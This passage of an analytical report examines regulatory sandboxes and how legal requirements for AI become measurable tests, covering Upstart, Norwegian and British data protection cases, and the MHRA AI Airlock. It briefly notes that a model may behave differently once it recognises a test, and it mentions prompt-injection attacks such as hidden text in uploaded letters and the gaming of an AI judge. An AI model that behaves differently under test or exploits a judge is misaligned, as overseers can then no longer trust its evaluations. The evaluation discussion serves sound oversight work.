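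These are Upstart's own figures, and the CFPB did not replicate them. Similar percentage increases in approval rates can also widen the gap between groups. If the traditional model approved 40 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, a 25 percent increase for both would bring the rates to 50 and 25 percent, and the gap would grow from 20 to 25 percentage points.

The last result comes closest to a measurable criterion. It had a property, a metric, test conditions and a consequence, since a large enough disparity would have led to more analysis. The CFPB's update does not give the threshold. The consequence was also mild, because further analysis does not by itself stop a lender from using the model.

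Upstart's model could be fairer than a traditional one and still less fair than another model the company could have built. The second no-action letter, from November 2020, therefore required Upstart to look for less discriminatory alternatives as well as test for differences between groups, according to the law firm Cadwalader's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter To Lending Platform's AI-Driven Underwriting Model* (2020).

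Relman Colfax, a law firm that monitored Upstart's lending independently of the CFPB, later tested a recent version of the model and identified an alternative that would probably have been workable and less discriminatory. This finding is compatible with Upstart's figures, because the two are based on different comparisons. In an earlier report, Relman Colfax stressed that it was not deciding whether Upstart had broken the law.

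### How the letter ended

The second letter required Upstart to tell the CFPB about significant changes to the model before making them. On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the agency it wanted to add many new variables. The CFPB replied that it needed time to examine them. Upstart then asked to shorten the letter's term to 18 months so that it would expire on 30 May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). The CFPB treated this as a request to end the letter and ended it on 8 June.

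Both sides had good reasons. The CFPB had to study the new variables to know whether they would put some groups at a disadvantage. Upstart said that credit markets were changing fast and that it would probably need further urgent revisions (Reg Report, *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws*, 2022). Waiting also carries a risk, because an outdated model keeps making decisions in the meantime and may misjudge who can repay.

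Politics may also have contributed. Upstart pointed to changing priorities at the CFPB, which had just replaced its innovation office. A month earlier, the CFPB had said its policies on no-action letters and sandboxes had "proved to be ineffective", according to Banking Dive.

Unlike Doctronic in Utah, Upstart could leave easily because it did not need the letter to stay in business. It gave up the letter's legal assurance but kept lending. The CFPB kept its ordinary powers but lost the advance notices and regular reports that the letter had required. If a condition delays product changes too much, a company may leave, and the regulator can end up with less information than a looser condition would have provided.

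### Keeping the criterion fixed while the model changes

A regulator can hold a model to a fixed criterion even as the model changes, because the criterion can apply to the model's decisions, whatever variables go into them. For example, the CFPB and Upstart could have agreed that Upstart may release a new version if it meets two conditions on the latest 50,000 applications. The gap in approval rates between men and women must be no wider than under the traditional model, and the company must have found no equally accurate model with a smaller gap. Upstart could have repeated the first test for each version without waiting for a full review.

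Each new version should be compared with a fixed reference model rather than the previous version. If each version may widen the gap by one percentage point, ten updates can widen it by ten points without any of them failing. Running the reference model and the new version on the same recent applicants also separates changes in the model from changes in who applies. Upstart's original plan already had this feature.

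Some properties take too long to measure this way. The first letter also raised the question of whether people from different groups with the same predicted risk actually defaulted at the same rate. Borrowers take months or years to default, so the company may replace the model several times before it has the answer. A new variable can also create a problem that existing tests miss. If shopping data revealed which applicants were disabled, a test that compared only men and women would not detect any resulting discrimination.

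A sandbox plan can deal with this by setting out in advance which changes the authority must review. If the benefits chatbot's developer only loads new housing rules, it could rerun the agreed accuracy test with fresh questions and launch the update if the chatbot passes. If the developer replaces the underlying AI model or lets the chatbot file applications, the authority would review the change first, within, say, 15 working days. The old version could keep running during the review as long as it passed its weekly checks. If it failed one, caseworkers would take over, so neither side could use the delay to keep a failing product in service.

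### Capture, endorsement and unequal access

Critics of sandboxes worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the companies it supervises. Sandboxes do create this risk, because they give officials a stake in the participants' success. In 2017, most of the FCA's indicators of success concerned completed tests, investment and product launches. An official whose programme depends on such figures has little reason to stop a promising firm.

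But close contact also lets regulators add protections they would not otherwise have thought of, such as the extra capital for the home-sale guarantee. The Upstart case is also evidence against the most cynical view, because the CFPB let a prominent participant leave instead of rushing its review. Publishing failures and customer losses alongside funding would reduce the risk further, because officials would then have to answer for the failures and losses as well as the funding.

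Another complaint is that admission works as a seal of approval. FF News reports that in a survey by Deloitte and the industry body Innovate Finance, some firms called acceptance a "badge of honour" that raised their standing with customers and investors. Cornelli and colleagues found higher funding as early as the first quarter after entry, whereas FCA tests last about six months, so some investors seem to respond to admission before there are final results.

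Regulators reply that they do not endorse products. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox application guide* states that the FCA cannot endorse a firm's proposition, and the CFPB put a similar disclaimer in its second letter to Upstart. When it terminated that letter, the CFPB also warned that the public might misread it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. But a disclaimer does little if investors see only the regulator's name. Publishing what a product was tested for and how it scored would give them something better to rely on. It could also make the regulator's name more persuasive, so the regulator should publish the test's limits with the score.

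Finally, critics object that sandboxes help some firms but not their competitors. Only about a quarter of the firms in the first cohort and 35 percent in the second came from outside London. Some firms could not run their tests as planned because banks refused them accounts. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the basic requirements for an insurer, even for a small test.

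The FCA can reply that it admits firms of any size and that start-ups have used the scheme most. Hellmann and colleagues also found signs that firms outside the sandbox benefit. When a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. The effect was not significant in every quarter they examined, so the evidence is encouraging but not firm. Any such benefit also does not help a firm that lost its place to a competitor.

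### The FCA's schemes for AI

AI is now among the most common technologies in applications to the FCA, which has set up separate schemes for it. The Supercharged Sandbox, which opened in 2025, gives firms data, computing power and software for experiments. It is closer to a technical sandbox than to a supervised trial on customers. The first round drew 132 applications, and the FCA supported 23 firms. The second round drew 199 applications and focuses on payments by AI agents, financial inclusion and fraud detection (Duncan, 2026, *FCA reveals details of second Supercharged Sandbox group with support from Anthropic*).

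AI Live Testing covers the next stage, when a firm wants to use an AI product with real customers. The FCA proposed it in April 2025 and named the first participants that December, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The firms discuss with the FCA how to evaluate their systems and what could go wrong. The FCA set no common pass mark in the September 2025 feedback statement that confirmed the scheme.

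Large banks can usually launch an AI product without joining a sandbox, so the FCA cannot demand much of them. It can still ask each firm to choose a metric and a pass mark before customers use the product, and to agree that the FCA will publish the result. The FCA's *Innovation Insights 2025* promised a focus on "clearer testing criteria" in 2026. For an AI adviser, one criterion could be how often a qualified person has to correct its advice, with a separate limit for advice that would have cost the customer money.

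## What data protection sandboxes have shown

Firms enter a data protection sandbox to find out whether the law lets them use people's data as they plan to, whereas they usually enter a financial sandbox to try a product on customers. The data protection regulators of the UK (the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO), Norway (Datatilsynet) and France (CNIL) have all used sandboxes to advise AI projects. In the best-documented cases, measuring the product could not have answered the main question.

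### Advice without exemptions

The ICO reported in 2020 that it had opened a trial version of its sandbox in September 2019 and received 63 applications. It chose ten organisations, visited them and agreed a plan with each. Nine had finished by March 2021, according to its review of the trial phase.

The full scheme is free, and applicants must show that their project has a public benefit. ICO staff help participants trace the personal data they collect and work out who is legally responsible for it. They also often review the data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to people and how the organisation plans to reduce them.

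Datatilsynet borrowed much of this method for an AI sandbox it launched in autumn 2020. Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen (2023) describe the scheme in *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens*, an evaluation Datatilsynet commissioned from the consultancy Agenda Kaupang. A project normally lasts three to six months and includes three to five workshops with lawyers, technologists and social scientists. Datatilsynet does not exempt participants from the law, approve their products or give them a platform for testing. It has said it does not intend to take corrective action during a project, but it keeps the power to do so.

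Participants in Norway's sandbox must agree to openness before they enter, and Datatilsynet publishes every project plan and exit report. But under the EU AI Act, either the participant or the authority can block publication.

The CNIL has given each round a theme: health in 2021, education in 2022 and AI in public services in 2023. Like the other two authorities, it offers advice but no exemptions.

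### NAV's sick-leave predictions

NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, must hold a meeting with people who have been on sick leave for 26 weeks, and with their employers, unless the meeting is obviously unnecessary. Its advisers must decide by week 17 whether to call one. NAV built a machine learning model to help them by predicting how long each person's sick leave would last. The tool was almost ready when NAV entered the sandbox, so Datatilsynet mainly checked legal work that NAV had already done.

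Datatilsynet assessed the use of the model separately from its training. When an adviser uses the model, NAV processes one person's data to make a decision the law requires. Datatilsynet thought existing law could allow this if the prediction was only one of several things the adviser considered. But to train the model, NAV needed the records of many people who were no longer on sick leave, including diagnoses and free text from sick notes. The laws NAV relied on do not clearly permit this, and a more intrusive use of data needs a clearer legal basis.

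In the exit report, NAV (2022), Datatilsynet therefore called the legal basis for training "doubtful". It added that NAV could use the model only if it had a legal basis for developing it, so the doubt about training extended to the whole project. Paul and Åm (2025) go further in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, a study of the Norwegian scheme, and write that NAV had no sufficient legal basis. The conclusion was guidance in either version, since Datatilsynet's *NAV*, an English summary of the project, states that sandbox conclusions are neither binding decisions nor prior approval.

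Under this reasoning, NAV needed a law that let it use former patients' records, however accurate the model's predictions were.

Datatilsynet also considered what would happen if NAV later removed the adviser from the decision. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. A person who ignores a summons to the meeting can ultimately lose sick pay, so an automatic summons might be unlawful. An automatic decision not to hold a meeting might be acceptable if the person had a real chance to ask for one.

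### A police tool without a legal basis

PrevBot is the clearest case of a plan that the law did not allow. The Norwegian Police University College and the University of Agder wanted to build a tool to detect adults grooming children in online chatrooms. They planned to train it on live conversations and on records from past criminal cases.

According to Paul and Åm, Datatilsynet found no legal basis for collecting the live conversations to build "linguistic fingerprints" of the participants. It also found that the law on police databases did not provide a sufficient basis for using the old case records. But officials resisted calling the result a plain no. They wrote 10 to 12 pages on training with court cases and described their answer as closer to "do it this way".

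Measured results would matter more to a parliament deciding whether to change the law to give the police access to everyone's chats, because a low error rate can't create that legal power by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PrevBot scans a million conversations, of which 100 involve grooming. If it catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 innocent conversations.

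Norwegian sandbox projects have often ended with a call for new legislation. Datatilsynet advised the developers of a tool that analyses pupils' learning to seek a legal basis in a pending amendment to the Education Act. Datatilsynet also reports that a project on using AI to archive public bodies' email recommended new archive legislation. Paul and Åm see a conflict of roles when the authority that enforces data protection law starts to treat that law as an obstacle to innovation. The concern is fair, but an authority that finds a gap in the law and publishes its reasoning leaves the decision to the legislature, which is better than quietly letting the project go ahead.

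### How often a number decided the outcome

No measured value decided the outcome for NAV, PrevBot or the British cases. Onfido, which makes facial recognition software, entered the ICO's sandbox with a project on bias. The main conclusion in Biometric Update's *Onfido’s use of biometric data for bias research meets legal requirements* is that Onfido could lawfully use people's biometric data to study bias. This conclusion allows the company to measure the gap in error rates between ethnic groups, an obvious metric for the project, but does not set an acceptable size for that gap.

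Good With, a start-up, was developing a chatbot to help give young adults a "financial readiness score". Users could type anything, so some would disclose health problems or other sensitive facts that the company did not want and planned to have software delete. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report 2024* (2024) describes how the regulator advised the company to tell users what to enter, what to leave out and what the software would delete. The ICO could also have asked how many sensitive details the software missed in 1,000 test messages, but its published advice concerns what users should know.

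One reason for the lack of numbers is that most Norwegian projects were at an early stage, when there was little to test. Another is that Datatilsynet had far more legal than technical expertise. The evaluators found that it could not match the technical knowledge of some participants or properly advise those who lacked such knowledge.

The law also leaves room for judgement. It allows organisations to process only the personal data that is "necessary" for their purpose, and the ICO notes that the UK's version does not define the word. Tests can still provide evidence of necessity. If NAV's model were right in 80 percent of cases when it used diagnoses and 79 percent when it did not, NAV would struggle to argue that it needs them. If the second figure were 60 percent, its argument would be much stronger, though someone would still have to decide whether the improvement justified the intrusion.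 NAV would also have to process the diagnoses to run the comparison, and it was unclear whether the law allowed this.

Acceptable differences in error between groups are harder to define. NAV had developed ways to compare the model's results across groups defined by sex, age and diagnosis, and it regarded calling an unnecessary meeting as a less serious error than missing a necessary one. Datatilsynet welcomed the chance to measure unfairness that is now hidden in advisers' everyday decisions. However, the exit report concludes that Norwegian equality law hardly permits anyone to set an acceptable percentage of discrimination.

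Anyone setting such a percentage would have to decide which error rates to compare. In an invented example, advisers wrongly skip the meeting for 8 percent of men and 12 percent of women, and the model would reduce these figures to 5 and 7 percent. The model is better for both groups and halves the gap, but women still do worse than men. It would pass a test that required it to be no worse than the advisers and fail one that required equal error rates. Datatilsynet left it to equality bodies to decide how to compare the discriminatory effects of different practices.

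A model can also score well on a measure that does not match its purpose. Some pregnant women take long sick leave but obviously do not need a meeting, so the model could predict the length of their leave perfectly and still lead advisers to call pointless meetings. Datatilsynet found this problem by examining the meeting's legal purpose, and testing the model's predictions would not have revealed it.

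### Where measurement could have helped

Finterai, another Norwegian participant, had a problem better suited to measurement. Banks must look for money laundering, but each bank has too few known cases to train a good detection model, and the banks cannot simply pool their customers' transactions. Finterai proposed federated learning, in which each bank trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model to a central computer, so the transactions never leave the bank. The central computer combines the changes and returns an improved model.

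The changes to a model can still reveal something about the data behind them. Testers can measure this by simulating an attacker who tries to tell whether a particular customer's data was used in training. If half the customers tested were in the training data, guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A result of 51 percent would suggest that this attack reveals little, while 80 percent would show a serious leak. The result depends on the attacker's skill and other knowledge, so a lawyer still has to judge which attacks are realistic. Stenstadvold and colleagues mention federated learning as an area where more technical expertise would help Datatilsynet see what a project could achieve.

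Human oversight is also measurable. Datatilsynet worried that busy NAV advisers might accept every prediction without thinking, and asked for routines to detect this. NAV could give advisers a set of closed cases that includes some predictions it knows to be wrong, and count how many of those they correct. Counting how often advisers reject predictions in their normal work would not be enough, because a low figure could mean either a good model or inattentive advisers. The same test would suit the caseworkers who check the benefits chatbot's answers.

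### What the evaluations found

Datatilsynet received 63 applications in its first four rounds, about two thirds of them from the private sector. The ICO also received 63 applications in its trial phase.

| Application deadline | Applications | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 25 | 4 |
| September 2021 | 21 | 4 |
| March 2022 | 11 | 3 |
| February 2023 | 6 | 2 |

Datatilsynet attributed the decline partly to less publicity and a more precise description of the projects it wanted. Ten projects had finished by April 2023, and Paul and Åm count 16 by the end of 2024. Public funding from 2020 to 2022 came to 21.2 million kroner, including spending on podcasts, events and other outreach. That is roughly 2 million kroner (about €200,000) for each of the first ten projects.

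Stenstadvold and colleagues based their evaluation on documents and 25 interviews, six of them with participants. The participants valued having a critical partner with legal authority, and the evaluators thought participants probably could not have gained as much elsewhere. This is a reasonable reading of the interviews, but the evaluation had no comparison group, and organisations that have received months of free advice have little reason to criticise it.

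The ICO's own figures are good evidence that participants found the scheme useful, but they too fail to show whether it protected the people whose data the products use. Eight of the 14 participants covered in its 2024 report answered a survey after their projects. All eight said they better understood how to make their product comply, and two put their savings at between £100,000 and £499,999.

The evaluations also don't establish how many products reached the public. The ministries that fund the Norwegian sandbox ask for the number of projects, the reasons for choosing them, their expected benefits and the resources used, but not for launches. Later outcomes are known for only some projects. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant with 15 users and decided against full deployment. In NAV's case, Paul and Åm found no sign that anyone had followed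 up the recommendation for a clearer law, which surprised the officials they interviewed. An official also told them that Datatilsynet was unlikely to return to a finished project to take enforcement action because its resources were limited.

A launch count could also mislead, as survival rates can for financial sandboxes, because it would record the university's decision as a failure.

### Why published reasoning travels further than a score

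An official told Paul and Åm that Datatilsynet chooses projects on the principle of "helping many by helping one". Legal reasoning suits this aim because organisations with very different products can face the same legal question. An agency planning a benefits chatbot can learn from NAV's case that permission to use claimants' data in a decision may not include permission to train a model on it. The agency would learn much less from the accuracy of NAV's predictions, which concern different people and a different task.

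Reasoning can also remain useful after the product is gone. The Cancer Awareness Trust, a charity, joined the ICO's sandbox to work on generative AI in health but went into liquidation before the ICO published its findings. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2026) on the project therefore concentrates on lessons that others can use, whereas a test score for the charity's system would now be of little use.

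The ICO has sometimes used lessons from its sandbox to improve its guidance for everyone. Yoti, which estimates people's ages with AI, entered the sandbox to extend its technology to children aged six to 12. The work led the ICO to clarify its guidance on when biometric data counts as specially protected data.

But published exit reports may not reach the right people. Outside experts told the Norwegian evaluators that the sandbox mostly reached "the congregation", meaning people who already followed Datatilsynet's work. The evaluators also found that some exit reports were too shallow for developers to use, and that few referred to earlier decisions or official guidance. Paul and Åm note that an authority that depends on participants' trust may be tempted to soften its public criticism.

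One advantage of scores is that another tester can repeat the measurement and find that it was wrong. An exit report on an AI system should therefore give the authority's reasoning alongside any test results, so that a developer elsewhere can reuse the method with its own data even if the score does not apply.

### A British sandbox with exemptions

Measured conditions may become more important in the UK. In January 2026 the ICO (2026) reported that it had secured funding to study a scheme that would let businesses test ideas under temporary exemptions from specific requirements. The existing sandbox is of limited help to companies that want to use real personal data in ways that push the boundaries of data protection principles, according to UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox* (2026).

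The ICO concluded in July that the new scheme was feasible but would need an act of Parliament and safeguards for people's rights and the regulator's independence (summarised in MLex's *Sandbox to test AI uses is only feasible with new legislation*, 2026). The ICO expected significant benefits despite limited demand.

Today the ICO can tell a company that its plan lacks a legal basis and leave the responsibility with the company. If it could exempt the company from the rule, it would have to decide how many people the company may expose to the risk, for how long, and what result would end the trial.

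## How legal requirements become tests and pass marks

Article 9(8) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Article 15 requires these systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Neither article sets numerical values for these thresholds or levels, whether for a benefits chatbot or any other product.

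"Prior defined" means the provider must choose the threshold before it sees the score. A provider that tests the chatbot, gets 91 percent and then declares 90 percent sufficient has not complied. The Act does not define "probabilistic thresholds", but the term most naturally means a limit on how often a system may fail. Since a test can only estimate that frequency, a complete threshold also includes a confidence level, for example 95 percent confidence that the chatbot gets fewer than 1 in 100 cases wrong.

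### Who chooses the numbers

The provider initially chooses what accuracy level is enough. Article 15 also requires it to state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so the benefits agency will at least see the figure. If a market surveillance authority later asks, the provider has to justify accepting 95 percent.

The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write European standards that are supposed to make this easier. A provider that follows one of these standards is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management (how a company organises its work) and did not settle how to measure accuracy. In 2026, Landa-Oregi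 and colleagues still describe the missing standards as a source of legal uncertainty for developers. Even the finished standards probably won't set a pass mark for benefits chatbots, because they have to cover every kind of high-risk system. They are more likely to explain how to choose a metric and justify a threshold.

In a sandbox, the authority and the provider can set the pass mark together. A practical starting point is the performance of the people who do the job now. Suppose two experienced caseworkers answer the same 1,000 enquiries and agree on 960. If one of them wrote the answer key, the other would score 96 percent, so a pass mark of 99 percent would require the chatbot to match one caseworker's habits more closely than an experienced colleague does. The authority could have a third caseworker decide the 40 disputed enquiries before the test, or exclude them and say so in the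 exit report.

### Six stages from requirement to result

Buscemi and colleagues adopt a six-stage method from RISE, a Swedish research institute, for getting from a legal requirement to a test result. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the stages could apply to the robustness requirement for the benefits chatbot.

1. Define the objective. The developer and the technical experts decide what robustness should mean for this product. They settle on correct advice for claimants who write long, muddled messages.
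2. Choose the type of test. The experts, coordinated by the authority, pick a test with natural variations in wording. They leave deliberate attacks, such as hidden text in uploaded letters, to a separate test.
3. Find a method. The experts look for a standard or a published technique. They take 500 past enquiries with known answers, write a muddled version of each without changing the facts, and plan to count how often a correct answer turns wrong.
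4. Build the test environment. The experts install the exact version of the chatbot, with the housing rules that applied when the claimants wrote, and switch on the logs.
5. Run the test. The chatbot answers 475 of the plain enquiries correctly. For 38 of those 475, or 8 percent, it gets the muddled version wrong.
6. Report the results. The experts and the developer find that 30 of the 38 messages ran to more than 400 words. The developer makes the chatbot ask for one fact at a time, and the experts repeat the test with new enquiries.

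Neither this method nor the wider 29-activity lifecycle that contains it has a step for setting a pass mark. The best place to add one is the end of the third stage. Before then, nobody knows what a score would mean, since losing 8 percent of correct answers is much worse when the cause is a few spelling mistakes than when it is messages that a caseworker would also have to read twice. After the fifth stage is too late, because the threshold would no longer be "prior defined". Buscemi and colleagues want the test environment to keep a tamper-evident log of data, software versions, settings and results. If the developer enters the pass mark in the same log before the run, the authority can check that it was set first.

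Each stage also narrows what is being assessed. Article 15 covers robustness in general, but the test in the example measures only how 500 rewritten enquiries affect the advice. A chatbot that passes could still be misled by hidden text in a letter. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that tools can standardise a test but cannot determine which questions to ask or how much weight to give the results.

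### How many trials a strict limit needs

Suppose the authority wants evidence that the chatbot almost never files an application without the claimant's consent, and will accept no failures in the test. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below the highest rate the authority allows, *n* must be large enough that this chance is at most 5 percent when *p* equals that highest rate.

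With a limit of 1 percent, 0.99ⁿ falls below 0.05 at 299 trials, so the safety check suggested for entry to a sandbox used 300. With a limit of 0.1 percent, the chatbot needs 2,995 trials without a failure. Dividing three by the limit gives the approximate number of trials needed.

A 95 percent confidence level means that a chatbot exactly at the limit would pass at most one time in 20. If 40 developers submitted such chatbots, about two would pass. The confidence level does not mean that a chatbot that passes has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit.

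The test can also fail good products. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.05 percent, half the 0.1 percent limit, would get through 2,995 trials without a failure only about 22 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 13,400. The authority can make the test fairer without weakening it by allowing a few failures and running more trials.

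| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance that a chatbot with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% |

The test in the last row is more practical when a computer can count the failures. A computer can compare thousands of filed applications with the consent records overnight. A caseworker who needs two minutes to judge each answer would take about 565 hours to judge 16,960 answers. Very strict limits are therefore realistic for failures that leave a clear record, but much less realistic for bad advice.

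These figures assume that the trials are independent. Testers often write a small number of scenarios and reword each one many times. If the experts write 30 scenarios in ten versions each, and the wording makes no difference, the 300 runs count as only 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 9.5 percent. If the wording matters a little, the effective number of trials is between 30 and 300. A test report should therefore give the number of separate scenarios as well as the number of runs.

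The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose the chatbot fails in 0.2 percent of short enquiries and 3 percent of long ones. If 5 percent of the test enquiries are long, its failure rate in the test is 0.34 percent, and it has about a 36 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If 30 percent of real enquiries are long, its failure rate in use is 1.04 percent, which is over the limit. Even if the test enquiries are identical to real ones, a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it than in real use.

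### When two fairness tests disagree

A system can pass under one sensible fairness metric and fail under another on the same results, and more trials can't solve this problem. In an invented example, 60 percent of the pensioners who ask the chatbot about housing support qualify for it, compared with 30 percent of the people under 25 who ask.

| | Pensioners | Under-25s |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants who ask | 1,000 | 1,000 |
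| Claimants who qualify | 600 | 300 |
| Qualify, and the chatbot says so | 540 (90%) | 270 (90%) |
| Do not qualify, but the chatbot says they do | 40 (10%) | 70 (10%) |
| Share of "yes" answers that are right | 540 of 580 (93%) | 270 of 340 (79%) |

In both groups, the chatbot recognises 90 percent of the people who qualify and wrongly encourages 10 percent of those who do not, so it is fair by the first metric. But a "yes" is wrong for one in five of the young people who receive it and only one in 14 of the pensioners, which makes the chatbot unfair by the second metric.

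The developer could make the chatbot more cautious about saying yes to young people. If it then said yes to 240 young people who qualify and 18 who do not, its "yes" would be right 93 percent of the time for both groups. But it would miss 20 percent of the young people who qualify and only 10 percent of the pensioners who qualify, so it would fail the first metric.

If *q* is the share of a group who qualify, and the chatbot answers "yes" to a share *t* of those who qualify and a share *f* of those who don't, then the share of "yes" answers that are right is *tq* / (*tq* + *f*(1 − *q*)). When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the chatbot can satisfy both metrics only if the groups qualify equally often or it never gives a false "yes".

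Someone therefore has to choose between the metrics, and the choice should depend on how each error affects people. A young person wrongly told "no" may lose a month's rent, while one wrongly told "yes" wastes an afternoon on a form, which favours the first metric here. For a system that decides whom to investigate for fraud, a false "yes" is more harmful, and the second metric would deserve more weight. Landa-Oregi and colleagues caution that a system can satisfy an established technical metric for bias and still conflict with court decisions.

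Small groups also limit what a fairness test can detect. With 600 pensioners and 300 young people who qualify, the margin of error on the gap between the groups is about four percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real gap of three points.

### What the AI Airlock tested

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has published unusually detailed test results from the AI Airlock, its sandbox for AI that counts as a medical device, which opened in spring 2024. Products go through up to three settings: workshops with experts, tests on a computer, and trials alongside clinicians in which nobody acts on the AI's output.

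According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), 40 companies applied to the pilot, five entered and four finished. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) states that the second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, received 51 applications and accepted seven products. The companies ran the tests in both phases. In the pilot, the MHRA did not see the test data or the products' technical files, because it wanted to find gaps in regulation rather than approve products. The results are therefore the companies' own measurements, and no product formally passed or failed.

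SmartGuideline, made by the company AutoMedica, answers doctors' questions about treatment. It builds its answers from passages it retrieves from official British guidelines, to avoid hallucinations (plausible but false statements). AutoMedica gave doctors clinical questions, each with an answer from either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o, without telling them which.

| Test round | System | Answers checked | Hallucinations | No answer given |
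|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| Early version | ChatGPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Later version | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later version | ChatGPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations in 436 answers. This is strong evidence that it did better than ChatGPT-4o, the comparison for which AutoMedica had calculated the sample size, but weaker evidence that it is safe. By the calculation used for the consent test, the result shows with 95 percent confidence only that the true hallucination rate is below about 0.7 percent. For a tool that answers 10,000 questions a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 70 hallucinations a day.

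The early version avoided hallucinations partly by leaving questions unanswered. A doctor who gets no answer may rely on memory, which the tool is meant to improve on, so a pass mark for hallucinations needs a second one for unanswered questions. The MHRA report is too generous in treating a missing answer as free of clinical risk because the doctor receives no information to act on. Some of the later failures to answer depended on how the question was worded. SmartGuideline could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

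AutoMedica also asked the system 1,000 questions ten times each and compared the answers by computer. The answers were 94 percent similar in meaning by one measure and 97 percent by another. This is reassuring, but the differences could still be harmful, because two answers can match in every word except the dose.

AutoMedica scored each system's risk by multiplying ratings of how likely and how severe its errors were. SmartGuideline scored 2, which counted as low risk, and ChatGPT-4o scored 9, which counted as high. The ratings depend on human judgement, since someone had to decide that a 5 percent hallucination rate is "moderate", and a stricter reviewer could have called it high.

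### Results that changed in real use

TORTUS, from the second phase, listens to consultations and writes the clinical notes. Its maker tested two safeguards, first on 492 simulated consultations and then on real ones. The first, the Shell, compares each passage of a note with the transcript and removes or corrects anything that is not in the transcript. The second, the Context Guardrail, screens text that clinicians type and blocks instructions outside the product's purpose, such as a request for a diagnosis.

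In its chapter of the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the company measured "drift", meaning unsupported content that could influence a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision. The Shell reduced drift by 86 percent in the simulations, from 2.2 to 0.3 percent of passages, and by 55 percent in real consultations, from 2.9 to 1.3 percent. The Context Guardrail worked well against planted instructions in the simulations but had no significant effect in real use, because clinicians rarely tried to manipulate the system.

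The simulations differed from real use. A large share concerned infections, and the recordings lacked the noise and interruptions of a real clinic. The company had only a transcript for 152 of the consultations, so it could not test speech recognition and note-writing together. If an authority had set a pass mark of 0.5 percent drift on the simulated consultations, it would have passed a product that missed the same mark in practice.

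The guardrail may still be useful despite its result, because it protects against attacks that are too rare in ordinary consultations for any benefit to show. It needs a separate pass mark based on tests with deliberate attacks. The pass mark for ordinary drift should come from ordinary consultations.

The unit of counting matters even more. The MHRA reports that about 39 percent of real notes contained signs of out-of-scope content without active safeguards, and 20 percent with them. The figures for individual passages were 2.9 and 1.3 percent. Both sets of figures are consistent if a typical note has about 17 passages, since any one of them can contain a problem. A company could therefore truthfully say that fewer than 3 percent of passages were affected, even when more than a third of notes were. A pass mark should count whatever the user relies on, which in this case is the whole note.

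With the Shell active, the source material supported 98.9 percent of passages in real notes. This metric, called precision, does not count omissions, so a note that left out a penicillin allergy could still score 100 percent. Some experts advising the MHRA wanted fewer than one error in 100 from automated transcription, while clinicians pointed out that they could not guarantee 99 percent accuracy themselves. Workshop participants preferred to combine the frequency and severity of errors. They also noted that doctors may check less carefully as a system proves reliable, so a high score can weaken the human review meant to catch the remaining errors.

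### Letting an AI mark the test

Testing firms and developers increasingly use a second AI model to score answers, because human scoring is slow and expensive. In the Airlock pilot, Philips tried this for software that writes the summary of a radiology report. Two radiologists reviewed the second model's scores for 70 summaries. They agreed with its clarity scores 84 percent of the time, but with its completeness scores only 65 percent.

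The AI judge gave higher scores to summaries that recommended further action, even when the recommendation was inappropriate, such as surgery. It also confused omissions with fabrications. A developer that trained its product to score well with this judge could end up with software that recommends further action too often. Philips did not have time to assess whether the summaries were clinically correct, and its test reports came from a public dataset that had also helped train the AI model it used. The MHRA later concluded from the second phase that an AI judge is not enough on its own.

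For the benefits chatbot, caseworkers could mark 300 answers and compare their marks with the judge's. The authority should separately check the judge's marks on the answers the caseworkers marked wrong, because if 285 of the 300 are right, a judge that approves everything agrees with the caseworkers 95 percent of the time but catches no errors.

Human experts are not always a reliable standard either. Octopath, an AI that examines tissue samples for cancer, detected 32 percent more dividing cells than pathologists, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra detections were real. A test that treated the pathologists' findings as the correct answers would have counted all those detections as errors. In such cases, the authority needs an independent check or has to treat the score as a measure of agreement with the experts, not of accuracy.

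### Differences that matter and differences that show

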